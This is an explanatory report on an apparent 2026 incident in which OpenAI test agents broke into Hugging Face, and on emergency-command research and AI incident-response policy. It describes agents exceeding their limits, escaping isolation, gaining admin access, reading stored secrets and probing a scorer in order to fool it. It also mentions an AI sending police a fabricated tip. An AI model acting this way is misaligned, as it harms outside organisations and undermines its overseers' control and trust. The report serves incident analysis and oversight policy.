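On Saturday 11 July 2026, AI agents began breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An AI agent is a program, built on an AI model, that carries out long tasks with little supervision. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing how well its agents could find and exploit security flaws. Nobody had told them to attack another company. Hugging Face contained the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI didn't work out that the agents were its own until 20 July.

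The attack was an AI control incident, an event in which AI agents take significant actions nobody told them to take and breach limits set by their operator. It was also an AI emergency, meaning it was urgent and no organization could stop it alone. Hugging Face could defend only its own servers and could not shut down agents running on OpenAI's.

### How the two companies found out

The fullest account of the response is the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. The same day, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents isolated from one another. About 700 of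 them took part in the attack.

The three researchers studied what the agents did, mostly between 7 and 13 July. Their study did not cover OpenAI's investigation or its planned fixes, so most of the timeline below relies on OpenAI's own account. Times are in UTC.

| Date | What happened | Who knew or heard |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchanged notes and reached the internet without permission. | An internal OpenAI team saw some of this. |
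| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in OpenAI's research network. | OpenAI's on-call responders, who advised that the test did not have to stop. |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI found that agents had taken over an internal server. It rebuilt the server and restarted its security tests. | OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the server's software, about a flaw. |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face. | Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion. OpenAI did not know its agents were involved. |
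| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack. | The public. Hugging Face had also told law enforcement. |
| 17 July | OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. | Neither company had made the connection. |
| 19 July | OpenAI received an alert at 12:03 and began stopping the tests at 17:37. | OpenAI's security team. |
| 20 July | The companies compared stolen credentials and found that they matched. | Both companies. |
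| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. | The public. |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shut down the family of models that had done most of the damage. | On 28 July OpenAI said it was notifying other services whose accounts the agents had used. |

### Warnings inside OpenAI

Responders investigating the alert on 27 June traced it to a security test called ExploitGym. They also saw that agents were using an internal server as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network. The test continued, and a week later the agents used the server so heavily that it crashed.

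OpenAI's leaders handled the crash as a security incident. Responders found an unauthorized administrator and took the server offline. But according to OpenAI, the leaders in charge did not know that the message board existed or understand why it mattered. The company's responders had identified it eight days earlier. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight.

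The police commander in the City Room at Manchester Arena also knew something that the decision-makers needed, and nobody asked him. But everyone at OpenAI worked for the same company, so bringing the facts together did not require a unified command. Someone there needed to collect every report about the agents and have the authority to keep the tests closed.

OpenAI has since promised to clarify who decides when to pause an activity, isolate systems, notify the people affected and approve a restart. That suggests it was unclear in July who held these powers. In ICS terms, the on-call staff lacked a delegation of authority that covered this kind of event.

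Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarized the technical report as showing that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warnings. The report's own wording is milder, and says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's blog post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says that they "should have". The blog post's wording is more accurate, because staff had seen agents go beyond their limits at least twice before the crash.

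### From the attack to the answer

Hugging Face found the intrusion with the help of its own AI monitoring. It fixed the flaws the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. It then had to reconstruct what the agents had done from a log of more than 17,000 events.

Hugging Face first tried to analyze the log with leading commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that using AI let the company finish in hours what would usually take days. Finding a usable model is the kind of supply problem a logistics section exists to solve, but Hugging Face had to solve it alone. OpenAI gave the company access to its program for trusted cyber defenders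 only after discovering its own role in the attack.

When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, it did not know which model had powered the agents. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July, based on a talk that OpenAI staff gave in August. CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face* cites Reuters' sources as saying that the companies did not communicate about the hack until around 20 July. These accounts may be compatible if the sources did not count a customer's inquiry. OpenAI told Reuters that the Reuters report contained several inaccuracies but would not say what they were.

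An alert from its own network led OpenAI to the answer. In the five and a half hours between that alert and the first shutdowns on 19 July, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as keys to other systems, and gained control of more of OpenAI's research computers. Some of these agents ran on a different model from the one that had led the attack on Hugging Face. They regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left on the server, so shutting down only the model that led the attack would not have been enough.

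The next day, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's server in its own evidence, but until the two companies spoke, each had only part of the proof.

### Who could stop the agents, and what governments knew

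Only OpenAI could end the test runs. Hugging Face could block the agents from its own servers, but not from the outside services they were using to store files and relay commands. Those services could have closed the agents' accounts if someone had told them in time. One account was on Modal, a company that rents out computing power. On 28 July, Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reported that Modal's technology chief had confirmed a break-in on a customer's system. Modal's own platform was not affected.

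Hugging Face had reported the attack to a law enforcement agency by 16 July, and no government body is known to have heard about it earlier. A source told Reuters that the company had contacted the FBI before OpenAI got in touch about its agents. The FBI declined to comment.

OpenAI's account of its initial response mentions lawyers, the security company CrowdStrike, METR, Redwood, Hugging Face and JFrog, but no government agency, and it gives no date for telling CISA. OpenAI may have told officials privately, since Axios reported that it was then seeking US government approval to release its most powerful model. Federal policy provides for a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, which could have included both OpenAI and Hugging Face, but neither company's first public statement mentions one.

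### The response compared with ICS

Nobody commanded the whole response. OpenAI's teams reported to its executives, and Hugging Face ran its own recovery. This was reasonable for most of the work, because each company knew its own systems and could repair them without the other's permission.

The arrangement was weaker for decisions that affected others. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the models most responsible. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and others derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down one more copy from the same family. Hugging Face had an interest in knowing that every copy was off, but it had no authority to order a search or check one.

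On 20 July, the two companies began to build a shared picture of the attack. They investigated together, and OpenAI contributed to the analysis that Hugging Face published later that month. That analysis, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), found that the agents had accessed only five customer datasets, all apparently related to the security tests. On 16 July, Hugging Face had not been able to rule out a much wider loss, because it was still checking whether the attack had affected customers or partners.

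OpenAI gave researchers from METR and Redwood about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and let them work in its offices for six days. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, but the researchers said it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's own report still did not include the instructions its staff had given the agents. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for independent investigations that look for the causes of such behavior in a model's training. METR accepts that a full investigation could take months, but suggests publishing basic facts sooner.

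Neither company has published a joint plan with objectives and assignments for both. OpenAI alone decided to pause some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on the latest models it planned to release. On 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold, while some other research was slowly resuming. OpenAI was entitled to make these decisions, but it had also decided alone to restart the tests on 7 July, which harmed other companies.

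No one spoke publicly for all the organizations either. OpenAI (2026) wrote in the title of its announcement that the two companies "partner" to address the incident, and it included a friendly quotation from Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue. This made the companies look coordinated, much as BP's joint press conferences with the Coast Guard had. Fortune (2026) reported that two days later OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions, and other AI executives were demanding more details. Hugging Face, Modal and OpenAI then released new facts separately.

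The two reports of 26 August emphasized different motives. In its blog post, OpenAI described looking up solutions to the test as a primary driver of the attack. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents could already produce the answers and mainly broke in to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI also described this behavior but gave it less weight. A joint spokesperson could have explained the disagreement, but preventing the researchers from publishing their view for the sake of a single message would have been worse than leaving it unexplained.

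### What a command structure might have changed

No unified command could have formed before 20 July, because nobody knew which organizations shared the emergency. OpenAI had the best chance to prevent the attack, on 27 June or 5 July. To stop the tests until someone understood the message board, it would have needed one person with the authority to do so and a rule that favored caution.

OpenAI now has such a rule for the most severe alerts from the software that monitors its models' reasoning. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company says its current monitoring would have caught the agents more than a day before they broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitors with hindsight, while studying this incident. Better detection alone would not have been enough, since the people who received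 the alert on 27 June understood much of what was happening and let it continue.

The attack left little time for a meeting. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one Hugging Face server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. An operational period at a wildfire lasts about as long. The attack also happened on a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that its response was slower than it wanted.

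It is also unclear what ended the attack. OpenAI credits Hugging Face with detecting and stopping it. Wijk and colleagues found that activity fell after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, but they do not know why so many ended then. Hugging Face's response and the end of those runs may both have helped, so the attack is weak evidence that a victim can stop hundreds of agents without help from the company running them.

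A shared structure might have helped most between 16 and 19 July. If Hugging Face had been able to ask every major AI developer, through one trusted contact, to check whether its own agents had reached Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI would have had a reason to search its records on 17 July instead of asking only about its data. If OpenAI had found the connection that day, it could have stopped the tests two days earlier and kept the agents from spreading through its research network on 19 July.

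This would mostly have protected OpenAI, because the intrusion at Hugging Face was already over. It also assumes OpenAI could have found the right records quickly among a huge number of tests. Hugging Face's evidence included the name of OpenAI's server, but OpenAI's report does not say when Hugging Face noticed it. If Hugging Face had noticed the name by the 17th, a single technical conversation between the companies might have been enough.

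Legal risk could have made that conversation harder. Hugging Face had filed a complaint with law enforcement, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that it was unclear whether the company would withdraw the complaint. Delangue said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Schneier, a security expert, asked why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under the US anti-hacking law. He compared the case to the Morris worm, an experiment that escaped onto the early internet in 1988.

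OpenAI's lawyers retained the outside experts who helped with its response. Companies often do this to keep findings confidential in case of a lawsuit. OpenAI still published a lot, including embarrassing details about June and July. But like BP after its spill, it controlled facts that could be used against it. Two companies may cooperate less willingly after a more damaging attack, or when the victim is a competitor.

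### The Medicare portal and the Irregular tests

An OpenAI agent had entered an Australian Medicare portal on 18 June, more than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The Australian government learned of this on 10 September, 84 days later. Hugging Face, by comparison, learned who had attacked it within nine days of the first break-in.

A delay like this can come from slow detection, slow reporting or both. Better monitoring would help with slow detection, while slow reporting calls for a deadline and a known person to contact. On 28 July OpenAI said that its review had found a few accounts that agents had accessed in other tests, and that it would keep notifying the owners of the services directly. The Australian government heard about the portal 44 days after that statement. Either the review had not found the entry by 28 July, or the news took weeks to reach the government.

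The delay mattered even if the agent did little harm. A government that runs a health service can check its records, close accounts and warn patients only after it knows that something has happened. Hugging Face detected the intruder itself and could start work before it knew who was responsible, but a victim that notices nothing depends on the developer to tell it.

In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had built the models, run the test and kept the records of both. More organizations held the facts when models from Meta and Google entered outside companies' systems during tests run by Irregular, a contractor that evaluates AI models' security skills. When a contractor runs the test, the laboratory knows the model best, the contractor knows what task it gave the model and how it set up the network, and the victim can see what happened on its own servers, so none of them can explain the whole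 event alone.

The power to stop the model may be divided too. A contractor can normally end its own test, while the laboratory can cut off access to the model if the model runs on the laboratory's computers. If the victim calls the laboratory first, the laboratory may not know which contractor or test is involved. The laboratory and the contractor can agree by contract who must stop the test and who must call the victim, but the victim has not signed that contract and may not know that either of them is involved.

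Government bodies also run such tests. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI later said incidents involving Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute were separate from the attack on Hugging Face. A government could therefore be the victim in one AI emergency, as Australia was, and the evaluator in another. As the evaluator, it would have useful facts about the test, but also an interest in how an investigation judged its precautions.

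## What the cases and the research show about when these systems work

Researchers who have studied the Incident Command System mostly accept that it works well for fires, but they disagree about whether it suits emergencies that also involve hospitals, companies, charities and politicians. The evidence is thin, even though many people have learned the system. *Lessons learned the hard way* (Wilson, 2013) reports that 5,095,275 people had taken FEMA's introductory online course by 5 April 2013. *The United States' Experience with the Incident Command System* (Jensen and Waugh, 2014) reviewed the research and stressed how little there was.

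### Eight disasters in the 1980s

The Disaster Research Center at the University of Delaware conducted one of the earliest independent studies, with funding from FEMA. *Disaster Analysis* (Wenger, Quarantelli and Dynes, 1989) drew on 192 recorded interviews from eight American disasters, which the research teams reached within hours. The disasters were two plane crashes, a train crash, three toxic spills or explosions, a hotel fire, and a tornado and flood that hit the same town.

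Many of the fire departments talked about ICS, but only two had planned for something close to the full system and then used it. For some of the others, ICS meant only that somebody was in charge. The two departments that used it responded to a plane crash in a place the study calls Norwood and a train crash in one it calls Maxwell. In both places the police and firefighters set up separate command posts. At Norwood the posts were far apart and had no direct way to communicate, so runners carried messages between them.

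Wenger and colleagues also objected to the way ICS hands command to more senior officers as they arrive. Each new commander needs a briefing, and in a noisy command post it is hard to remember everything and pass it on. Command changed hands several times at both crashes. Under ICS, commanders are supposed to call for crews only as needed, but in practice the system seemed to encourage them to send too many. Both sites were small, and the crowd of vehicles caused traffic jams that slowed the response. The fire departments had little use for volunteers, and the local emergency management agencies, which were supposed to coordinate everyone, often did not know what the police and firefighters were doing.

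The researchers traced much of this to the military style of command behind ICS. A community lacks the hierarchy that a fire department already has, and imposing one during a disaster is likely to start arguments about authority. The researchers considered ICS an improvement on what fire departments had done before, and probably effective for forest fires, which they had not studied. But they concluded that the evidence did not justify adopting it for every organization and every disaster.

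The researchers' evidence that the services worked separately is strong, but it is less clear that ICS was to blame. At the hotel fire, where ICS was not fully in use, police officers at first kept firefighters out of the burning building, and responders disagreed about whether the fire chief or the police chief was in command. The interviews averaged 24 per disaster, so only about 48 would have concerned the two crashes where departments used the full system. The researchers also warned that most of the eight events were not major disasters. Nobody at any of the sites tried a joint command, so the study could not test what is now the main solution to the separate posts the researchers criticized.

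The study's more useful comparisons are between organizations that had worked together and those that had not. Norwood's fire department had developed its system with its neighbors and used it with them in earlier emergencies, and their crews worked well together at the crash. Maxwell's fire department had not prepared with its neighbors in this way, and crews from outside were confused about who had authority. In a third community, Richdon, police and firefighters belonged to one public safety department and cooperated well during a fire and toxic spill. But the department had left the local transportation authority out of its planning, and coordination with the authority broke down.

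### A hierarchy that people can adjust

Later researchers focused more on how ICS copes with surprises. Bigley and Roberts (2001) studied a fire department and argued that its hierarchy was reliable because people could adjust it. Firefighters could improvise within a structure that everyone understood, and commanders could reshape that structure as a fire grew. The study is good evidence that a hierarchy need not be rigid, but it is weaker evidence about organizations working together for the first time, because firefighters in one department share training, equipment and an employer.

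Moynihan, in *From Forest Fires to Hurricane Katrina*, compared ICS in several emergencies and called it a "hierarchical network". No single organization has everything a large emergency requires, so many have to take part, but a loose network may decide too slowly. ICS therefore gives the network a temporary chain of command. Moynihan thought ICS had worked well for forest fires but that responders had not used it successfully in Katrina. In a 2009 article, he argued that success depends on trust, the number of organizations involved, and their shared experience.

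*A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS* (Buck, Trainor and Aguirre, 2006) gives the clearest list of conditions under which ICS works. The researchers examined nine disasters attended by FEMA's urban search and rescue teams, which look for people in collapsed buildings. They found that ICS works best when its users already form a community, when the work is routine for them, and when few new groups and ways of working emerge during the response. After a flood, for example, residents with boats may start rescuing people before any commander knows about them or has assigned them a supervisor. Because disasters often don't meet these conditions, Buck and colleagues expected that the federal attempt to base all disaster management on ICS would fall short.

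The conditions proposed for the Incident Command System (ICS) to work well are convincing but hard to test. A routine emergency with familiar partners is easier to manage under any system, so a good result does not show that ICS helped. Researchers would have to compare similar emergencies managed with and without it.

In *An Analysis of the Incident Command System*, Chang (2015) questioned whether ICS is a single kind of system. He used a distinction from Burns and Stalker's study of twenty industrial firms in England. Firms that relied on ranks and fixed rules suited stable conditions, while firms that relied on cooperation coped better with change. Chang looked for both patterns in two official ICS documents and three training courses, then conducted 28 interviews about how people use the system. He found both patterns, along with nine decisions that can push a response toward one or the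 other, including whether to have a single commander or a unified command and how many people each supervisor directs.

Two responses that both claim to use ICS may therefore have little in common, which makes it hard to say whether "ICS" succeeded. Chang found his interviewees through referrals, so they may have had similar views. He had also been a fire officer and warned that he might favor the stricter parts of the system.

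### Too little command or too much

Chang attributes much of the dispute over ICS to the size of the emergencies each side has in mind, since its defenders tend to write about everyday incidents and its critics about catastrophes. Senior users in California told the researcher Dana Cole that its main benefits included a hierarchy set in advance, common terms and a limited span of control. Among the critics, Quarantelli, one of the researchers behind the 1989 study, thought disasters were too complicated for a system that relied on one person to make all the decisions. After Hurricane Andrew in 1992, Neal and Phillips argued that decentralization let new organizations form to meet people's needs. Neal and Webb, who observed the response to Katrina, wanted ICS redesigned.

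Size is only part of the explanation. The Manchester bombing happened in one foyer, yet the response suffered badly from a lack of shared command.

Those who think there is too little command want someone to be accountable for the whole response. *Managing Disaster* (Moore, 2006), an article for police officers, argues for one commander responsible for all the strategic goals. The best evidence for this view comes from cases in which some people had what others needed and nobody put them in touch, as with the fire service's stretchers in Manchester.

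The Dutch researchers Jelle Groenendaal and Ira Helsloot, among others, believe that nobody can command a large emergency from the center. Crews act on their training and on what they can see, often before an order could reach them. The helicopter rescues after Katrina, which the Coast Guard and the National Guard ran separately, are good evidence for this, as is the Fukushima plant manager's decision to keep pumping seawater despite a call from Tokyo telling him to stop.

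*Situational incident command in the fire service*, a Dutch study, used simulations to compare methods of command. It proposes changing the current method to match what commanders do in practice, and adding tools that limit the harm from their mistakes. Simulations have an advantage over case studies because researchers can give two groups the same emergency. But political pressure, such as a phone call from a governor, is hard to simulate.

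The rescues in Louisiana suggest that both sides are partly right. Crews should decide how to lift a family off a roof, but someone with a wider view should choose where to set the family down, because buses, food and doctors have to be there.

ICS is supposed to divide decisions roughly this way, with commanders setting objectives and supervisors working out how to meet them. A column in Domestic Preparedness defends ICS on similar grounds, arguing that critics confuse its purpose, which is to provide standard roles for managing any disaster, with decisions about strategy and tactics, which vary with the type of disaster. That is a fair reply to the claim that one person must decide everything, but it does not address the worry that senior people under pressure will ignore the division, as Japan's ministers did when they tried to manage work inside a nuclear plant.

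### The cases side by side

The table compares the emergencies described in earlier sections. Some never had a joint command, so the column on timing gives the nearest equivalent.

| Case | Main parties | Legal authority | Technical means | Tie-breaker | Preparation | Time to a joint command | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Center, 2001 | Fire department and two police forces | Fire department in the lead, but each service acted independently | Firefighters in the towers; police in helicopters | The mayor's emergency office, on paper | A directive two months old | None in the 102 minutes before the second collapse | Police warnings did not reach the fire chiefs; 343 firefighters died |
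| Pentagon, 2001 | At least seven organizations | County for the fire, FBI for the crime, military for the building | Fire crews from the county and its neighbors | The county's incident commander, for the rescue | Joint exercises and almost daily use of ICS | 4 minutes, under one commander | No rescuers hurt when part of the building fell |
| Katrina, Louisiana, 2005 | The state, three federal commands and the parishes | Split between the governor and federal officials | National Guard, Coast Guard and active-duty troops | None between state and federal leaders | Few state staff knew ICS | 13 days to joint objectives | Many rescues, but slow evacuations |
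| Katrina, Mississippi, 2005 | The state, FEMA and local centers | Split as in Louisiana | State, local and federal crews | None between state and federal leaders | Joint planning and extensive training | 2 to 3 days | Both leaders thought their command worked |
| Deepwater Horizon, oil spill, 2010 | Coast Guard, BP and five states | The federal coordinator | BP's contractors and the Coast Guard | The coordinator | Exercises without key politicians | 10 days to a national command | A huge cleanup, with money wasted on berms and boom |
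| Deepwater Horizon, closing the well, 2010 | BP and at least four federal bodies | The coordinator, later Admiral Allen | BP | The coordinator, later Allen | Little for a blowout in deep water | 60 days until BP had to submit every containment step | Oil stopped after 87 days |
| Fukushima, 2011 | TEPCO, the regulator and ministers; later soldiers, police and firefighters | The plant manager, subject to government orders | The plant's crews | The prime minister | A plan that ministers bypassed within hours | 3½ days | Three meltdowns; information improved once ministers joined TEPCO |
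| Manchester Arena, 2017 | Two police forces, ambulance and fire services | Each service over its own staff | Police at the scene; firefighters elsewhere | None | Exercises whose lessons nobody applied | 94 minutes until all three types of service were at police headquarters | Firefighters came too late; one victim would probably have lived with a better response |
| SolarWinds and Exchange, 2020–21 | Federal agencies and thousands of network owners | CISA over civilian agencies; owners over private networks | The owners and their suppliers | The White House, for agencies only | A federal plan from 2016 | Coordination groups after 3 and 13 days | Agencies disconnected or patched quickly; private owners could refuse |
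| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | One company and several agencies | The company | The company | Not needed for the shutdown | The company could act alone | None | Pipeline shut in just over an hour; fuel shortages followed |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Two companies and outside services | Each company over its own systems | Only OpenAI could end the test runs | None | No known joint plan | 9 days to a shared investigation | Hugging Face contained the attack; agents went on spreading inside OpenAI |

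A severe disaster can delay a joint command, so the time taken to form one doesn't reliably measure how well the responders performed. The flooding of New Orleans, for example, both delayed a joint command and made the disaster worse.

The choice of cases is a more serious problem. Governments order inquiries after failures, so emergencies that went well leave much less evidence. Suppose 100 emergencies had no joint command, 95 of them ended well, and inquiries examined only the other five. Every inquiry would find that a joint command was missing, even though its absence usually did no harm.

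*Lessons We Don't Learn* observes that reviews repeatedly identify broken communications and fractured command, and that responders can predict the findings. Agencies may be failing to fix these problems, but investigators could probably find poor communication in almost any large emergency, including successful responses such as the one at the Pentagon.

Many of the judgments come from people or organizations that took part, including those on Mississippi, the oil spill and the attack by OpenAI's agents. Surveys have a similar weakness. *Emergency incident management* reports 579 responses from 24 agencies in Australia and New Zealand, which use a similar system. Staff were highly satisfied with the overall structure and with who reported to whom, but less satisfied with communication. Such surveys can show what users dislike, but they do not measure whether the structure saved lives.

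Nobody can rerun these emergencies under a different command arrangement. Moynihan noted that none of the reviews after Katrina questioned the basic wisdom of ICS, so they did little to test whether something else might have worked better. There are also too few cases for much confidence. The Pentagon and Mississippi had the best preparation in the table, and both responses went comparatively well. But if half of all responses went well regardless of preparation, there would still be a one in four chance of both going well.

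### Conditions that recur, and the exceptions

Even so, experience of working together is the factor with the most consistent support. It appears in the Arlington and Mississippi cases, and in Norwood and Richdon in the 1989 study. Buck and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from different disasters. This evidence is stronger because some of the comparisons involve the same disaster, or the same organization with different partners.

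Manchester is an exception, because its services had held exercises but had not fixed the faults these exposed. Exercises in the Gulf before the oil spill left out key politicians. An exercise probably helps only if the people who will make the decisions take part and then fix what went wrong.

After Hurricane Katrina, New York sent a team to help New Orleans firefighters. On 6 September 2005, more than 160 New York officers and firefighters worked at nine major building fires, according to Fire Engineering. Fighting the fires helped the two departments trust each other, and they set up a unified command with shared objectives. People who do the same job and use the same professional terms may need only a hard day together to build that trust. The state and federal officials in Louisiana had less in common and many more responsibilities to divide.

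Early contact between the people who know about a danger and the people who can act on it matters almost as much. Lack of contact did harm in New York, Manchester and Fukushima, and inside OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face. In each case, the people with the relevant facts had not reached the person with the power to act, or nobody was clear about who that person was. None of these cases was mainly a well-informed disagreement that a commander could have settled.

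Putting people in the same room does not always keep them informed, as when news of Operation Plato came late in Manchester. Some actions also require no contact between organizations. Colonial, for example, could shut down its pipeline alone.

Colonial's speed suggests that responses go better when one organization has both the authority and the technical means to act. At the Macondo well, these were split between organizations, which weakened the government's early oversight. But OpenAI had both the authority and the means to stop its tests, yet it restarted them. An organization that controls everything may also ignore harm to others, as happened to drivers in the Southeast when gasoline ran out.

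The government and BP eventually managed the separation well, but officials took almost three months to get the experts and data they needed to question BP's plans. In an emergency that lasts a weekend, officials would need to have both beforehand.

A tie-breaker is neither essential nor sufficient. Mississippi's leaders cooperated without one, and Louisiana got the berms it wanted during the oil spill even though a federal coordinator had the final say. A tie-breaker is most useful when two organizations with good claims have failed to agree and time is short, as with the air tankers in the Pasadena exercise.

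A tie-breaker can be a limit agreed in advance instead of a person. At the Macondo well, the time limits that both sides had accepted before the July test helped settle the argument over whether to reopen the well.

The number of parties had less effect than Moynihan's argument suggests. A partnership between two leaders worked in Mississippi, but OpenAI and Hugging Face, also only two organizations, took nine days to connect their evidence. At least seven organizations worked together at the Pentagon. The number probably matters more when each party has to agree to a decision. CISA could order civilian agencies to disconnect SolarWinds' software in a day, while thousands of private owners each had to decide whether to do so.

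## Who current plans would put in charge of an AI emergency

No published US plan names a person who could order an AI company to shut down its agents in an emergency. Companies control their own systems. Since the attack on Hugging Face, federal bodies have taken up the problem, but their role is to collect reports, give advice or prepare recommendations. The European Union and China have stronger powers on paper, though the EU's generally do not cover tests of unreleased models.

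The table compares the main plans as they stood in early December 2026. Here, "ordering a stop" means making whoever runs the agents shut them down. The Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, which explains some of the names.

| Plan or body | Who is named | Can they order a stop? | Who takes part | Who settles disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US key practices for AI control incidents | The operator, meaning the organization running the agents | Yes, for its own agents | The operator, its auditors and the organizations its agents affect | Nobody |
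| White House accord with AI companies | Each company that signed | Only for its own systems | Six companies and federal officials | Nobody |
| Super Intelligence Force | Jay Clayton, the chair | No known power to | Senior officials, who consult companies and others | The president |
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services, to receive reports | No | Developers of the most powerful models | Nobody |
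| EU AI Act | The European Commission | It can make a company restrict or withdraw a model on the EU market | Developers and national authorities | The Commission, subject to the EU's courts |
| Britain's emergency arrangements | A lead department, then senior ministers | Probably, through emergency regulations | Departments and local responders | The prime minister and cabinet |
| China's emergency system | The State Council or a local government, depending on severity | Yes, under broad emergency powers | Government and party bodies | The next level up |
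| US–China incident channel | Neither government | No | The two governments | Nobody |

### What the operator is supposed to do

On 16 October 2026, CISA, the NSA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for handling AI control incidents. It is mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

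The operator should write a policy in advance for responding to particular scenarios, and build systems that enforce it automatically. If agents exceed their limits, the operator should automatically shut down the affected runs and pause similar agents, according to the National Law Review. With automatic shutdown, nobody has to find the right manager in the middle of the night. Participants at a NIST workshop in May warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond, MeriTalk reported.

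People still decide when to restart. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that an operator should resume only if its senior leadership is satisfied with the risk. Before operations resume, staff should check that the monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work. They should also test whether the improved controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agents did, and record the risk they are accepting.

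These steps might have stopped OpenAI from restarting its tests on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face. A replay of the agents' activity would probably have exposed the message board that OpenAI's leaders did not know about. Approval by senior leaders alone would not have been enough, because leaders had handled the server crash as a security incident and the tests still resumed.

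The practices are less clear about who is in charge when two organizations share a test. If a contractor such as Irregular tests a laboratory's model, each organization could reasonably consider itself the operator, or each could expect the other to act. Participants at the NIST workshop asked for clear responsibilities across vendors and their partners. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that they also wanted contracts to cover vendors' duties and when to report an incident in more detail.

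### What the victim can do

*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, argues that NIST's guidance neglects the organizations that agents break into. It counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorized actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. About half the incidents affected an outside party. In one, an Anthropic model sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and nobody detected it for 72 days.

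The criticism is partly unfair, because the practices tell operators to notify the organizations affected, including those whose systems the agents only passed through, and to share timelines and transcripts with those organizations' responders. They also recommend a channel through which outsiders can report an incident to the operator. Hugging Face could not have used such a channel in July because it did not know which company to contact.

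But a victim has no say in whether the operator has stopped enough agents or may restart them. If Hugging Face had wanted proof in late July that every copy of the model was off, the practices would have supported a request for information but given the company no way to require an answer. They also include no rule for who decides if a victim wants the tests to stay closed and the operator wants to reopen them.

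The agencies' definition of a control incident creates another problem because it excludes actions that an attacker caused. If a criminal hides instructions in a web page and an agent follows them, the agencies treat the action as instructed. This distinction is useful in an investigation, but responders may not know the cause in the first hours. On 16 July, Hugging Face did not even know whose agents had attacked it. Until someone identifies the cause, responders need a plan that works whether or not an attacker was responsible.

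A control incident can also happen without hacking. The guidance mentions agents that move machinery, contact outsiders or make payments without permission. If an agent opened valves at a chemical plant, the plant might need the fire service more than a network engineer. PPD-41, the directive that divides a cyber response among three federal leads, might not apply if no one had attacked a network.

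### NIST's unfinished guidance

The federal government began this work before the summer's attacks. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) quotes the administration's AI Action Plan, which calls for adding AI to existing incident response doctrine. This would spare responders from learning a separate system for AI, but the gaps in the existing doctrine would then apply to AI incidents too. In a cyber incident, for example, no one can give orders to both agencies and companies.

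Slides from the same workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority. Incident response is dealing with the event itself. Most of the US arrangements of late 2026 improve sharing and reporting, but a government could receive a perfect report and still have nobody with the authority to act on it.

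Internal Report 8621, NIST's report on the workshop, which more than 400 people attended, describes plans to update the agency's main guide to incident response. The update may include one part on cyberattacks involving AI and another on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. NIST is also forming a group on monitoring and containing agents. The report sets no deadlines, according to MeriTalk.

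Participants pointed out that isolating one computer may not contain an agent, because the agent can have access to many tools and connected services. Responders may also have to cancel the agent's credentials. The owners of those services would then need to act quickly, and some might be companies that have never dealt with the operator. The report identifies the technical problem well but, as a record of a workshop, puts nobody in charge of solving it across several organizations.

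### Jay Clayton and the Super Intelligence Force

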